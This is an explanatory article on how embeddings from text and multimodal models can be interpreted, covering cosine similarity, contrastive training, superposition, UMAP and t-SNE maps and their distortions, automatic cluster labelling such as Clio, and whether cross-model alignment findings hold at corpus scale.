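# Interpreting embeddings across large corpora and many modalities

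## What are embeddings, and what does it mean to interpret them?

An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a trained model called an embedding model produces to represent an input such as a document, photograph or sound clip. Training gives related inputs similar vectors, so a computer can use the words "boats at a quay" to find an untagged photograph of a harbour by comparing their vectors. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that look things up in documents use embeddings heavily. People also use them to study a large corpus, which is the collection of inputs that a set of embeddings represents.

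The numbers in an embedding look like noise to a person. Interpreting embeddings means finding out what information they encode and how they encode it, in terms that someone can check against the original inputs.

Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 is a typical recent model. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe a network that splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token, taking all the others into account. The network then averages those vectors, converts the average into 768 numbers and scales the result to length one. A one-line message and an 8,000-token report both become 768 numbers, so the report loses much more information.

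### Similarity and neighbours

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, is the usual measure of how alike they are. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the vectors point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction) and does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

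Rescaling an axis does change the cosine. If the first axis is stretched tenfold, the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) become (30, 4) and (40, −3), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.98. No information is lost, since dividing the first coordinate by ten restores the old vectors, but the two now look nearly identical. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes a related point about directions inside neural networks, whose overlap depends on the chosen metric as well as on the directions themselves. A cosine of 0.8 in one model's space therefore has no fixed meaning outside that space.

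An item's nearest neighbours are the items in a collection whose embeddings are most similar to its own. Much of the practical value of embeddings comes from finding these neighbours. The AI company Mistral describes search, classification and the removal of duplicates as the same operation. To search, a system embeds the query and returns its nearest neighbours. To classify a picture, it embeds the names of the possible classes and picks the one nearest to the picture's embedding. To find duplicates, it looks for neighbours that are unusually close.

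### How training places the vectors

An embedding model learns where to place each input through contrastive training, without engineers assigning positions. This training needs only pairs of inputs that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a picture and its caption. The model embeds both halves of each pair along with many other items in the same batch, which act as wrong answers. Engineers often add hard negatives, which are wrong answers that resemble the right one. Training then adjusts the model so that each input moves closer to its partner and away from the wrong answers.

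Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner, 0.6 with a hard negative and 0.1 with an unrelated item. The standard loss function divides each similarity by a small constant, the temperature (here 0.1), and takes the exponential: e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e⁶ ≈ 403 and e¹ ≈ 3. The partner's share of the total is 88%, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that share, about 0.13. If the partner's similarity rises to 0.9, its share rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. Training pushes the query away from the hard negative but barely from the unrelated item, because the unrelated item contributes almost nothing to the total.

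The vectors encode whatever helped the model tell partners from non-partners, and the training pairs determine what counts as a partner. *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes models that the Chinese company Tencent built for its WeChat app and trained on several hundred million pairs. Some pairs join a web image to the text around it, and others join a question to its answer, a video to the name of its class, or two items that people had graded for relevance. "Similar" therefore has several meanings in the same space. Both the Google and Tencent models also accept a short instruction that names the task, so one text can have more than one embedding.

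Distillation can shape an embedding model's geometry as well as contrastive training. In the first stage of its training, EmbeddingGemma 2 learned almost entirely by reproducing the vectors of a larger model, so some of its geometry comes from that model.

### One space for several kinds of input

A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images, audio or video. A shared space is a single vector space into which one model, or a matched set of models, maps several modalities so that their embeddings can be compared. Most of the models that companies released in 2026 to create shared spaces go well beyond pairing images with captions.

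EmbeddingGemma 2 takes text, images, audio, video and mixtures of these, such as a video interleaved with its soundtrack and timestamps. It has 744 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), few enough to run on a phone or laptop. WeMM-Embedding comes in versions of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and covers text, images, video and scanned or laid-out documents, but not audio. Tencent uses it in WeChat to help recommend and search for videos, articles and products. Zhou and colleagues report gains in 14 A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a service. Mistral Multimodal Embed, or Clipstral, released on November 30, 2026, has 1.2 billion parameters and handles images, video and text in many languages. Mistral offers it for search, classification and dataset curation. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (Cholakkal, 2026) adds speech, other sounds, images, video and documents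 to the embedding space of an existing text model by training the new parts to match the embeddings of written captions.

Even when images and texts share an embedding space, they often occupy separate regions of it. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

### Concepts as directions

Most attempts to read embeddings start from the linear representation hypothesis. A concept here is a property that a person can name, such as "dog" or "formal tone". The hypothesis holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space, and that an embedding is a weighted sum of such directions:

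embedding(x) ≈ z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + zₘ(x)·aₘ

Here aᵢ is the direction for concept i, and zᵢ(x) is how strongly the input x exhibits that concept. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of the word "Paris", which a model might represent as a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with almost no weight on "baseball".

Arithmetic on embeddings sometimes matches how meanings combine, but not reliably. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) reports that in embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" is almost as close to the embedding of "red ball" as the embedding of "red-colored ball" is. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) found additive structure in word, sentence and graph embeddings, but also failures that recurred across models. In a famous early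 result, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent everything this way, from a weak one, that they represent some things this way. The strong version is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues propose dropping the general question and making claims that each concern one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset.

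*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) shows why the dataset belongs on that list. The researchers tested 46 image models on pictures of "two" and "three" in several forms: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within each form, they matched every "two" with a similar "three" and subtracted one embedding from the other. If the step from two to three is a direction, these differences should point the same way. Within a single form, they did so more than chance would explain in every model. But when the researchers applied the direction from one form to another, such as from digits to fingers, it did better than chance in only 46.9% of cases. The figure was 18.3% for the step from "dry" to "wet" and 81.7% for "ancient" to "modern".

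Beating chance is also a weak test. In SigLIP, an image-text model that did comparatively well at counting, the average cosine between the estimated direction and the actual differences was 0.65 to 0.86 within a form and 0.17 to 0.54 across forms. So the directions exist, but many hold only within one form. A direction for "three" found among digits may miss most of the threes elsewhere in a corpus.

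### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but people can name far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five. The directions for the five properties then pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

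Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference. Neighbouring spokes of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so a full signal on one also produces about a third of a signal on each neighbour. This interference is tolerable as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

Overlap between directions shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that, for any fixed limit on overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions are enough to recover concepts from an embedding with a weighted sum. The number is proportional to k² log m, where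 m is the total number of concepts and k is the most that can be present in any one input. It grows slowly as m increases, but roughly quadruples when k doubles. The embedding of a crowded photograph or a long report should therefore be harder to interpret than that of a snapshot of a dog.

These proofs establish what a space can hold, but not how a given embedding model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that numbers that respond to several unrelated things do not by themselves prove superposition.

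A single coordinate of an embedding, say the 412th number, would be hard to interpret even without crowding. Rotating all the embeddings in a corpus together changes every coordinate but leaves every cosine, and therefore every search result, the same. Contrastive training on cosines therefore does not favor one set of axes over another. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word embeddings, and *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) gives a proof for a class of statistical models that use embeddings.

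As a partial exception, Google and Tencent both trained their models so that the first few hundred numbers also work alone as a shorter embedding. This makes the early coordinates more important as a block, but the axes within the block are still arbitrary. Finding readable parts therefore means looking for directions that run across many coordinates. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. People may not have names for the directions it finds.

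### Four things people want to know

People may interpret embeddings for quite different purposes, and a method that works for one can be useless for another.

Sometimes the goal is to interpret a single vector. A company that stores embeddings of medical letters, for example, may need to know what a thief could reconstruct from one of them. A vector is a lossy summary, and no method can recover the information it has dropped, although a method that writes fluent text may invent something plausible in its place. Small details are easily lost. Csákány (2026), in *Clipstral*, introduced a test of small details in high-resolution pictures, and on the full images every model scored within 10 points of chance. It also matters whether the information in a vector has any effect. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a known property from embeddings, can show that the property is present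 but not that it affects which items come out as neighbours.

Others want to know why two vectors are similar, for example to explain why one document came first in the search results or why another did not appear. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, point out that a similarity score depends on both inputs together. An explanation therefore has to attribute the score to pairs of parts, such as a word in one text and a word in the other, and standard techniques that attribute a result to parts of a single input are not enough. The score also combines shared meaning, shared topic, relevance to a question and word overlap. Vectors that are close together may not be equally useful for a task. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared three ways to derive a sentence's vector from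 the same model and found that the distances between the vectors did not predict how well each version performed on language tasks.

A curator with a hundred million images, or a developer about to train a model on them, wants to know which topics the corpus holds, in what proportions, and what is missing. The weak points are how items are sampled and how groups of them are named. A kind of item that occurs once in a million appears a thousand times in a corpus of a billion, yet a random sample of 100,000 will miss it nine times out of ten. Nobody can inspect every group, so a language model usually writes the labels from a handful of examples, which may not be typical of the rest.

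The fourth aim is to learn about the model itself, such as whether it groups whales with fish or with mammals, and whether it treats a spoken word and a written one as the same thing. A corpus offers only indirect evidence, because a pattern in the embeddings may come from the collection or from the model. Separating the two requires comparing several models on the same items, or several collections embedded by the same model. Access to the training data would help, but Xie (2026) notes in *OpenEmbed* that the companies behind the leading multimodal models keep at least part of their training data private, and releases a competing family of models together with its 51 million training pairs. Lee and colleagues observe that a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

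### The arithmetic of size

Embedding collections can be very large. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers store up to two billion vectors in one index and 10,000 indexes in one storage bucket, according to its *Amazon S3 Vectors is now generally available* (2025). Most collections are far smaller. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Vectors Reaches GA, Introducing "Storage-First" Architecture for RAG* (2026) reports that customers loaded over 40 billion vectors into more than 250,000 indexes during the service's trial period, an average of roughly 160,000 per index. But a billion vectors is a realistic figure for a big platform or a web-scale training set.

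A billion embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up about 4.1 terabytes, which fits on a few disks. Shorter embeddings take up less space. When Zhou and colleagues cut theirs from 2,048 numbers to 256, an eighth of the size, the model kept 98.7% of its performance on image and video tasks.

There are too many inputs behind the vectors for one person to review. Looking at one per second, eight hours a day, every day, would take 95 years.

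Comparing every pair of items is harder still. A billion items form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and a machine that compared a billion pairs per second would take 16 years. A large cluster of AI chips could do this much faster, but the scores alone, at four bytes each, would fill two million terabytes. A corpus ten times larger has a hundred times as many pairs. So in practice, search systems use approximate indexes that examine only the promising parts of the space. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB now supports real-time vector search* (2026) advertises recall above 99%, meaning the index returns at least 99 of every 100 true neighbours. A shopper probably won't notice the missing one, but it could matter to someone counting rare items if the index tends to miss the same kind of item each time.

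The size of the corpus limits some methods more than others. Reading all 4.1 terabytes once, at a gigabyte per second, takes little more than an hour, so a method that reads each vector once can cover the whole corpus if it reduces the vectors to a summary small enough to inspect. A method that needs neighbours has to approximate them, and one that needs a person or a language model to look at the items themselves has to work from a sample.

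## What can maps and clusters of a corpus show?

People often first see a large set of embeddings as a map. Each item is a dot on a plane, similar items tend to land close together, and the dots form clumps that a person can zoom in on. To make the map, software embeds every item, finds each item's nearest neighbours, lays the items out in two dimensions, groups them into clusters and writes a short label for each cluster.

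Most maps use one of two layout methods, t-SNE (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) or UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018). Both keep neighbours together but preserve longer distances less accurately.

### How UMAP places the dots

UMAP starts by listing each item's k nearest neighbours, where k is often 15. It then gives each neighbour a weight between 0 and 1:

weight(i → j) = exp(−(d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

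Here d(i, j) is the distance between the two embeddings, and ρᵢ is the distance from item i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP sets the scale σᵢ separately for each item, so that the item's k weights add up to log₂ k.

Suppose UMAP uses k = 4 neighbours, and an item in a crowded region has neighbours at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The weights must add up to log₂ 4 = 2, which makes them 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. An isolated item with neighbours ten times as far away, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, gets the same weights. UMAP therefore discards most of the information about how crowded each region is. Ten thousand nearly identical product photos may take up as much of the map as ten thousand loosely related essays.

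The weights in the two directions can differ, because j may be one of i's closest neighbours while j has many neighbours closer than i. UMAP combines weights a and b into a + b − ab, so 0.54 and 0.30 become 0.68. If neither item is among the other's k nearest, the pair gets a weight of 0, whether the items are moderately similar or have nothing in common. In a corpus of a million items with k = 15, at least 99.997% of pairs have a weight of 0.

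To make the layout, UMAP usually starts from a rough arrangement that it computes from this network of weights. It then repeatedly pulls linked dots together and pushes each one away from a few others that it picks at random. The aim is to make closeness on the map match the weights. If μ is a pair's weight and r is the distance between its dots, closeness is ν = 1 / (1 + a·r²ᵇ), where a and b are constants, and the quantity to minimise is

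−Σ [μ log ν + (1 − μ) log(1 − ν)]

The first term pulls linked dots together and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. The formula doesn't require two unlinked clumps to be the right distance from each other.

Any flat map loses some information. A plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far apart, while a 768-dimensional space can hold 769. If a corpus covers ten topics that are equally unlike one another, a flat map has to place some of them closer together than others.

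The map also depends on the user's settings. A small k tends to break the map into many islands, and a large k blurs fine detail. Another setting, which McInnes and colleagues regard as "essentially aesthetic", controls how tightly dots can pack. So the size of a clump, its tightness and the width of the gap beside it are poor evidence about the corpus.

### Speed and size

UMAP became popular partly because it was fast. McInnes and colleagues used it to lay out 200,000 Google News word vectors in six minutes. A common version of t-SNE took 4.7 hours, and a faster variant took 11 minutes. UMAP laid out the full set of 3 million word vectors in about 200 minutes. Its largest test, with 30 million points, took two weeks on a large-memory machine.

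Newer software is faster. Standard UMAP moves dots as soon as it draws each random pair, so the result depends on the order of the draws. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, instead keep the layout fixed while they use a grid to calculate the combined push on every dot, then move all the dots at once. They tested this on 71 datasets, ranging from 150 items to 4.17 million. Most contained measurements of single cells rather than embeddings of documents or images. On ordinary processors, ibUMAP was typically 3.3 times as fast as the standard software. On a graphics chip, for the six datasets of at least a million items, it was typically 1.4 times as fast as cuML, a leading rival.

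For the Google News word vectors, ibUMAP took 27 seconds to find the neighbours and build the network, and 3 seconds to arrange the dots. The first step took 27 minutes when the map had to be exactly the same every time. The fast neighbour search on graphics chips can return different neighbours on each run, so the repeatable mode uses an exhaustive search.

Software can now display millions of points without much difficulty. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) showed 3.6 million in a web browser, representing 1.8 million prompts that people had written for an image generator and 1.8 million of the resulting pictures. WizMap divides the map into square tiles and labels each with keywords that are common there and rare elsewhere. It labelled the 1.8 million prompts at three zoom levels in about 55 seconds on a laptop. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple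 tool that draws 4 million points at 60 frames per second and more than 10 million at 25. The tool also links the map to charts of other information, such as each item's date or price.

Screen resolution is a harder limit. The Embedding Atlas test used a view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, or 2.56 million pixels, so 4 million dots outnumber them. A billion items would put about 390 on each pixel. At that scale, people see only shading and labels, and have to trust the software's grouping.

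### Clumps that come and go

UMAP's random choices can change the map it produces. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, found that maps from different runs could look substantially different even though the loss, UMAP's own measure of error, hardly varied. A low loss therefore doesn't show which map to believe.

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, with fewer runs for the largest. Some maps barely changed between runs, while others changed a lot. For one artificial dataset of circles, even the number of visible clumps varied, so two analysts with identical settings could have reported different numbers of groups. They suggest lining up many runs and plotting each item at its median position.

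The starting arrangement can also affect a map's apparent large-scale structure, as Kobak and Linderman showed, so Chen and colleagues held it fixed in some of their experiments. Individual dots can be unstable even when the rest of the map is stable. GhostUMAP2, a method that Jung, Fujiwara and Jo published in 2026, finds dots that move when the starting positions or random pushes change slightly. This is a useful check before reading meaning into an outlier.

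However, repeated UMAP runs can agree on a pattern that is not real. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP on points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a single round cloud with no clusters. The median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run, and both showed dense and sparse patches that the distribution does not have, because every run fitted the same chance variation in the sample. Adding a little random noise (1% or 5%) to the data before each run reduced these false patches without greatly affecting the quality scores. Rerunning UMAP on the same data tests only the layout method, so adding noise helps check whether a pattern depends on chance variation in the sample.

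The theory of t-SNE shows a similar asymmetry. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that the method recovers clusters that are well separated in the original space. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that how clustered the data are can't be reliably inferred from the plot. They constructed data in which all the points were nearly the same distance apart, and t-SNE drew two distinct clusters. In another of their examples, the data split easily into two clusters apart from one badly placed point, and t-SNE drew a shapeless blob.

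This kind of error can do harm outside research. A project to sequence the genomes of a million US volunteers plotted genetic data with UMAP and coloured the points by self-reported race. Critics objected that the neat clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined. Nylund and colleagues attribute the separation between the clusters to UMAP.

Even a perfect layout would show only the similarities that the embedding model had learned. Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *InfoCIR*, built a tool for searching images with CLIP, a widely used image-text model. They found that UMAP could group CLIP's embeddings by artistic style instead of by the subjects that users cared about. Someone surveying a picture collection could mistake a cluster of watercolours for a topic and miss that pictures of dogs were scattered across the map.

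### Can a score pick out a good map?

Many scores compare a layout with the original vectors, and their results can conflict sharply. Chen and colleagues report five of these scores for the 66 datasets on which they could run every method. The table shows the medians, and higher is better.

| Score | What it measures | Standard UMAP | ibUMAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthiness | Whether new neighbours on the map were already fairly close | 0.990 | 0.985 |
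| Continuity | Whether neighbours lost from the map are still fairly close | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Neighbourhood preservation | Share of the 15 nearest neighbours kept | 0.370 | 0.344 |
| Triplet accuracy | How often the map shows correctly which of two items is closer to a third (chance is 0.5) | 0.725 | 0.702 |
| Distance correlation | Agreement between the rankings of distances | 0.607 | 0.549 |

Standard UMAP scores almost perfectly on the first two measures, but the third shows that it typically loses nearly two thirds of an item's closest neighbours. Trustworthiness can stay high because it penalises a false neighbour by its true rank relative to the size of the whole collection. If a map of 100,000 items gets all 15 neighbours of every item wrong, and the false neighbours have an average true rank of 500, the penalty is 2 × (500 − 15) / (200,000 − 46), or about 0.005. The map then scores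 about 0.995 for trustworthiness and 0 for neighbourhood preservation.

An item ranked 500th out of 100,000 may be similar enough for someone who wants to know roughly what a region contains. It is useless for finding duplicates or the closest match to a photograph, and those searches should use the original vectors instead.

ibUMAP is faster than standard UMAP and its maps vary less from run to run, but it is less faithful on four of the five measures. Another program, TorchDR, kept slightly more neighbours (0.377) and got more triplets right (0.765) than either, but ibUMAP was typically 1.5 times as fast as TorchDR on the same graphics chip.

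Other quality scores reward layouts with visibly separate clusters. *A new visual quality metric for Evaluating the performance of multidimensional projections* (2024) gives an example of a layout that does well on such a score but preserves neighbourhoods poorly. Someone who picks the map with the most clearly separated clusters may therefore get more distortion. Combining several scores helps, but Chen and colleagues cite work by Machado, Behrisch and Telea, who found that even a diverse set of scores cannot establish that a layout is accurate.

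### Clusters with automatic labels

A program can find clusters in the dots on the map or in the original vectors. Embedding Atlas finds them from the density of the dots, which is fast and gives labels that match what the user sees. But a false gap in the layout can then become a boundary between clusters.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters for 56,962 cells. They ran standard UMAP five times and clustered the dots each time with HDBSCAN, a method that looks for dense regions. The layouts were similar, with a median correlation of 0.94 between their distances, but about 21% of the cells changed cluster between a typical pair of runs, and the number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45. With ibUMAP the correlation rose to 0.999, but 22% of the cells still changed cluster. Fixing the random seed makes the clusters repeatable but doesn't make them correct.

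Clustering the original vectors avoids this problem. Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, does so to find out how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A language model first summarises what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio turns each summary into a 768-number embedding and groups the embeddings by k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. UMAP only supplies the positions for an interactive display. (The tool Latent Scope instead uses the features of sparse autoencoders to help with clustering.)

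Clusters also need names. WizMap's keyword method resembles one by Grootendorst, who developed the BERTopic software. Grootendorst's method joins all the documents in a cluster and finds the words that set the cluster apart. This covers every document but produces a list of words instead of a description. Clio gives a language model 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 outside it that are closest to its centre, and asks for a name and description that fit the first set but not the second. Clio then arranges the clusters into broader and broader groups.

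Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries. At that rate, a billion conversations would cost about $490,000. Their largest reported analysis used a sample of 2.3 million conversations.

In a test of Clio's accuracy, Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters and then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and 84% in a second set about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs. People also reviewed 183 clusters of real conversations and judged that about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. They found 99% of the cluster names accurate for ordinary conversations and 96% for conversations that safety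 systems had flagged.

These are good results for broad topics, but they don't show that Clio can find small groups. The 20 topics in the main test each had nearly 1,000 conversations. An accurate label can also be too broad. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the label for a varied cluster may obscure important subtopics.

Suppose a cluster contains 10,000 conversations about cooking, and 100 of them are about picking wild mushrooms. A random sample of 50 will contain no mushroom conversations about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and three or more only 1.4% of the time. Under Clio's instructions, the cluster's name should reflect most of the summaries, not just one or two. So the label will almost certainly be about cooking, and the overview won't show the mushroom conversations. A sample would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

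The problem gets worse if the corpus grows faster than the number of clusters. A billion items in 10,000 clusters average 100,000 per cluster, so a group of 1,000 items would make up 1% of its cluster, the same share as the mushroom pickers. Labelling every cluster from 50 members would mean reading only 0.05% of the corpus.

More and smaller clusters would help if the embedding model separates mushroom picking from the rest of cooking. Clio's broader groups cannot help, because Clio builds them by merging small clusters, and a group that never had its own cluster stays hidden. Someone who already suspects that the group exists can do better by asking about it directly. Clio can have a language model answer a yes-or-no question about every conversation in a sample, and Anthropic used this to find conversations about US politics before the 2024 election. This does not help people who do not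 yet know what to ask, and labels are most useful to them.

### From a pattern to a finding

The makers of these tools mostly present them as ways to form hypotheses. Tamkin and colleagues call Clio's output a starting point that needs further validation, and Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff used the cluster as a lead, concluded from their own investigation that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them.

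This is a fair defence of maps and clusters, but it means that the ideas they suggest must then be tested. Ren and colleagues illustrate Embedding Atlas with an imaginary analyst who maps 196,630 wine reviews, colours them by country and sees regional clusters. The analyst guesses that wines from the same region taste more alike, but the reviews could equally cluster because they name local grapes and places. To check, the analyst could delete those names, embed the reviews again and compare the cosine similarities of the full-dimensional vectors within and between regions, one grape variety at a time. This test should use reviews that the analyst didn't use to form the guess, and ideally a second embedding model. Even a positive result would only show how critics write about wine, so the analyst would still need a blind tasting to support a claim about taste.

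Wang and colleagues give a similar example with image prompts. Their imaginary researcher sees that a region of the map about movies has many prompts but few pictures, and suspects that the image generator is bad at realistic faces. The pattern could also arise because UMAP distorts density, or because the modality gap can separate pictures from the prompts that produced them. The dataset records which prompt produced each picture, so the researcher could have people judge the faces in the pictures that came from movie prompts.

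Neither team tested with real users whether its tool leads to more true discoveries or more false ones. In a controlled user study by Dravilas and colleagues, people found images faster and more often with InfoCIR than with a basic search interface. But InfoCIR combines a map with several other aids, and it is easier to check whether someone has found a chosen image than whether a claim about a whole corpus is true.

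A pattern's absence from a map also needs checking. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a kind of behaviour is absent. A probe may also easily recover an attribute from the original vectors even when that attribute looks randomly scattered on the map.

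## Do findings from small samples hold for large corpora?

Researchers often test a claim about embeddings on a thousand items and then apply it to models in general. Whether the claim holds for a corpus of millions depends on what they measured. The best-studied case is the comparison of image models with separately trained text models. On a thousand captioned pictures, the two kinds of model share more neighbours as they improve, but on 15 million they share hardly any of their closest neighbours.

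The models were trained separately, so each has its own space, and researchers look for an item's neighbours within one space at a time. The modality gap, which separates images from texts inside a shared space, does not apply here.

### Two ways to compare two models

Nobody can compare two models' embeddings number by number. One model may produce 768 numbers and the other 3,200, and the axes are arbitrary in both. But the image model can embed n pictures while the text model embeds their captions, and a researcher can then check whether the same items come out as neighbours. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

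score = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in the first model, and B(i) is the same for the second. Identical sets give a score of 1. Unrelated models score about k/n by chance. The exact value is k/(n − 1), because an item can't be its own neighbour.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities at once, not only those between neighbours. The researcher subtracts the average embedding from every embedding in each model, then computes the dot product of every pair of items. If Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of items i and j in the first model and Lᵢⱼ is the same in the second, then

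CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between two tables of similarities. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are five captioned photographs, three of cars and two of dogs. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding is a single number, and its nearest neighbours are the numbers closest to it.

| | Car a | Car b | Car c | Dog d | Dog e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
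| Image model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Text model | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

The image model places car a beside car b, perhaps because the photographs show the same pose. The text model places car a beside car c, perhaps because the captions name the same make. With k = 1, only the two dogs have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4, against 0.25 by chance. With k = 2, each car has the other two cars as neighbours in both models, and each dog has one of its two neighbours in common. The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8, against 0.5 by chance.

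When embeddings are single numbers, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. Subtracting their average, 5, from each model's embeddings gives (−5, −4, −2, 4, 7) and (−5, −2, −4, 4, 7), so CKA is (106/110)² = 0.93. The scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.93 therefore all describe the same two models, which both separate cars from dogs but arrange the cars differently.

### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data, goals and modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph and its caption, for example, both come from the same scene. They argue that few representations work well for many tasks at once and that a larger model is more likely to find the best one, so good models should end up with similar representations whatever kind of data they learned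 from.

Huh and colleagues measured the alignment between language models and image models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the image models, and the relationship was nearly linear. But the highest score was only 0.16, and they left open whether that meant weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

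If the strong form of the hypothesis were true, someone exploring a corpus could use almost any good model and see the same neighbours.

### From a thousand items to 15 million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but enlarged the gallery, the collection from which each model's neighbours are drawn. The galleries held 1,024 Wikipedia items, one million Wikipedia items, and 15 million captioned images from the web collection LAION. They mainly compared DINOv2, an image model trained without text, with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They removed near-duplicates and used exact search, so no neighbours were missed through approximation. The table gives k/n as the chance level.

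| Neighbours compared | Score, 1,024 items | Chance | Score, 15 million items | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

At k = 10, the number of neighbours the two models shared fell from more than one per query to about one per twelve queries. Some agreement remains, since this is still thousands of times the chance level. But identical models would share all ten neighbours at any gallery size, and agreement above chance doesn't show that the models are close to identical. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

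In a small gallery, a photograph of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour only because nothing closer is available. A larger gallery contains closer matches, and an image model and a text model find different ones. The image model may pick a car in the same pose, while the text model may pick a caption about the same make. When the gallery grew from 1,024 to a million items, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the image model DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the text model OpenLLaMA.

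The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours, k, was set to 1% of the gallery size, or about 10 in the smallest gallery and 150,000 in the largest. Both models can place a car among vehicles but differ on which vehicle is most similar to it.

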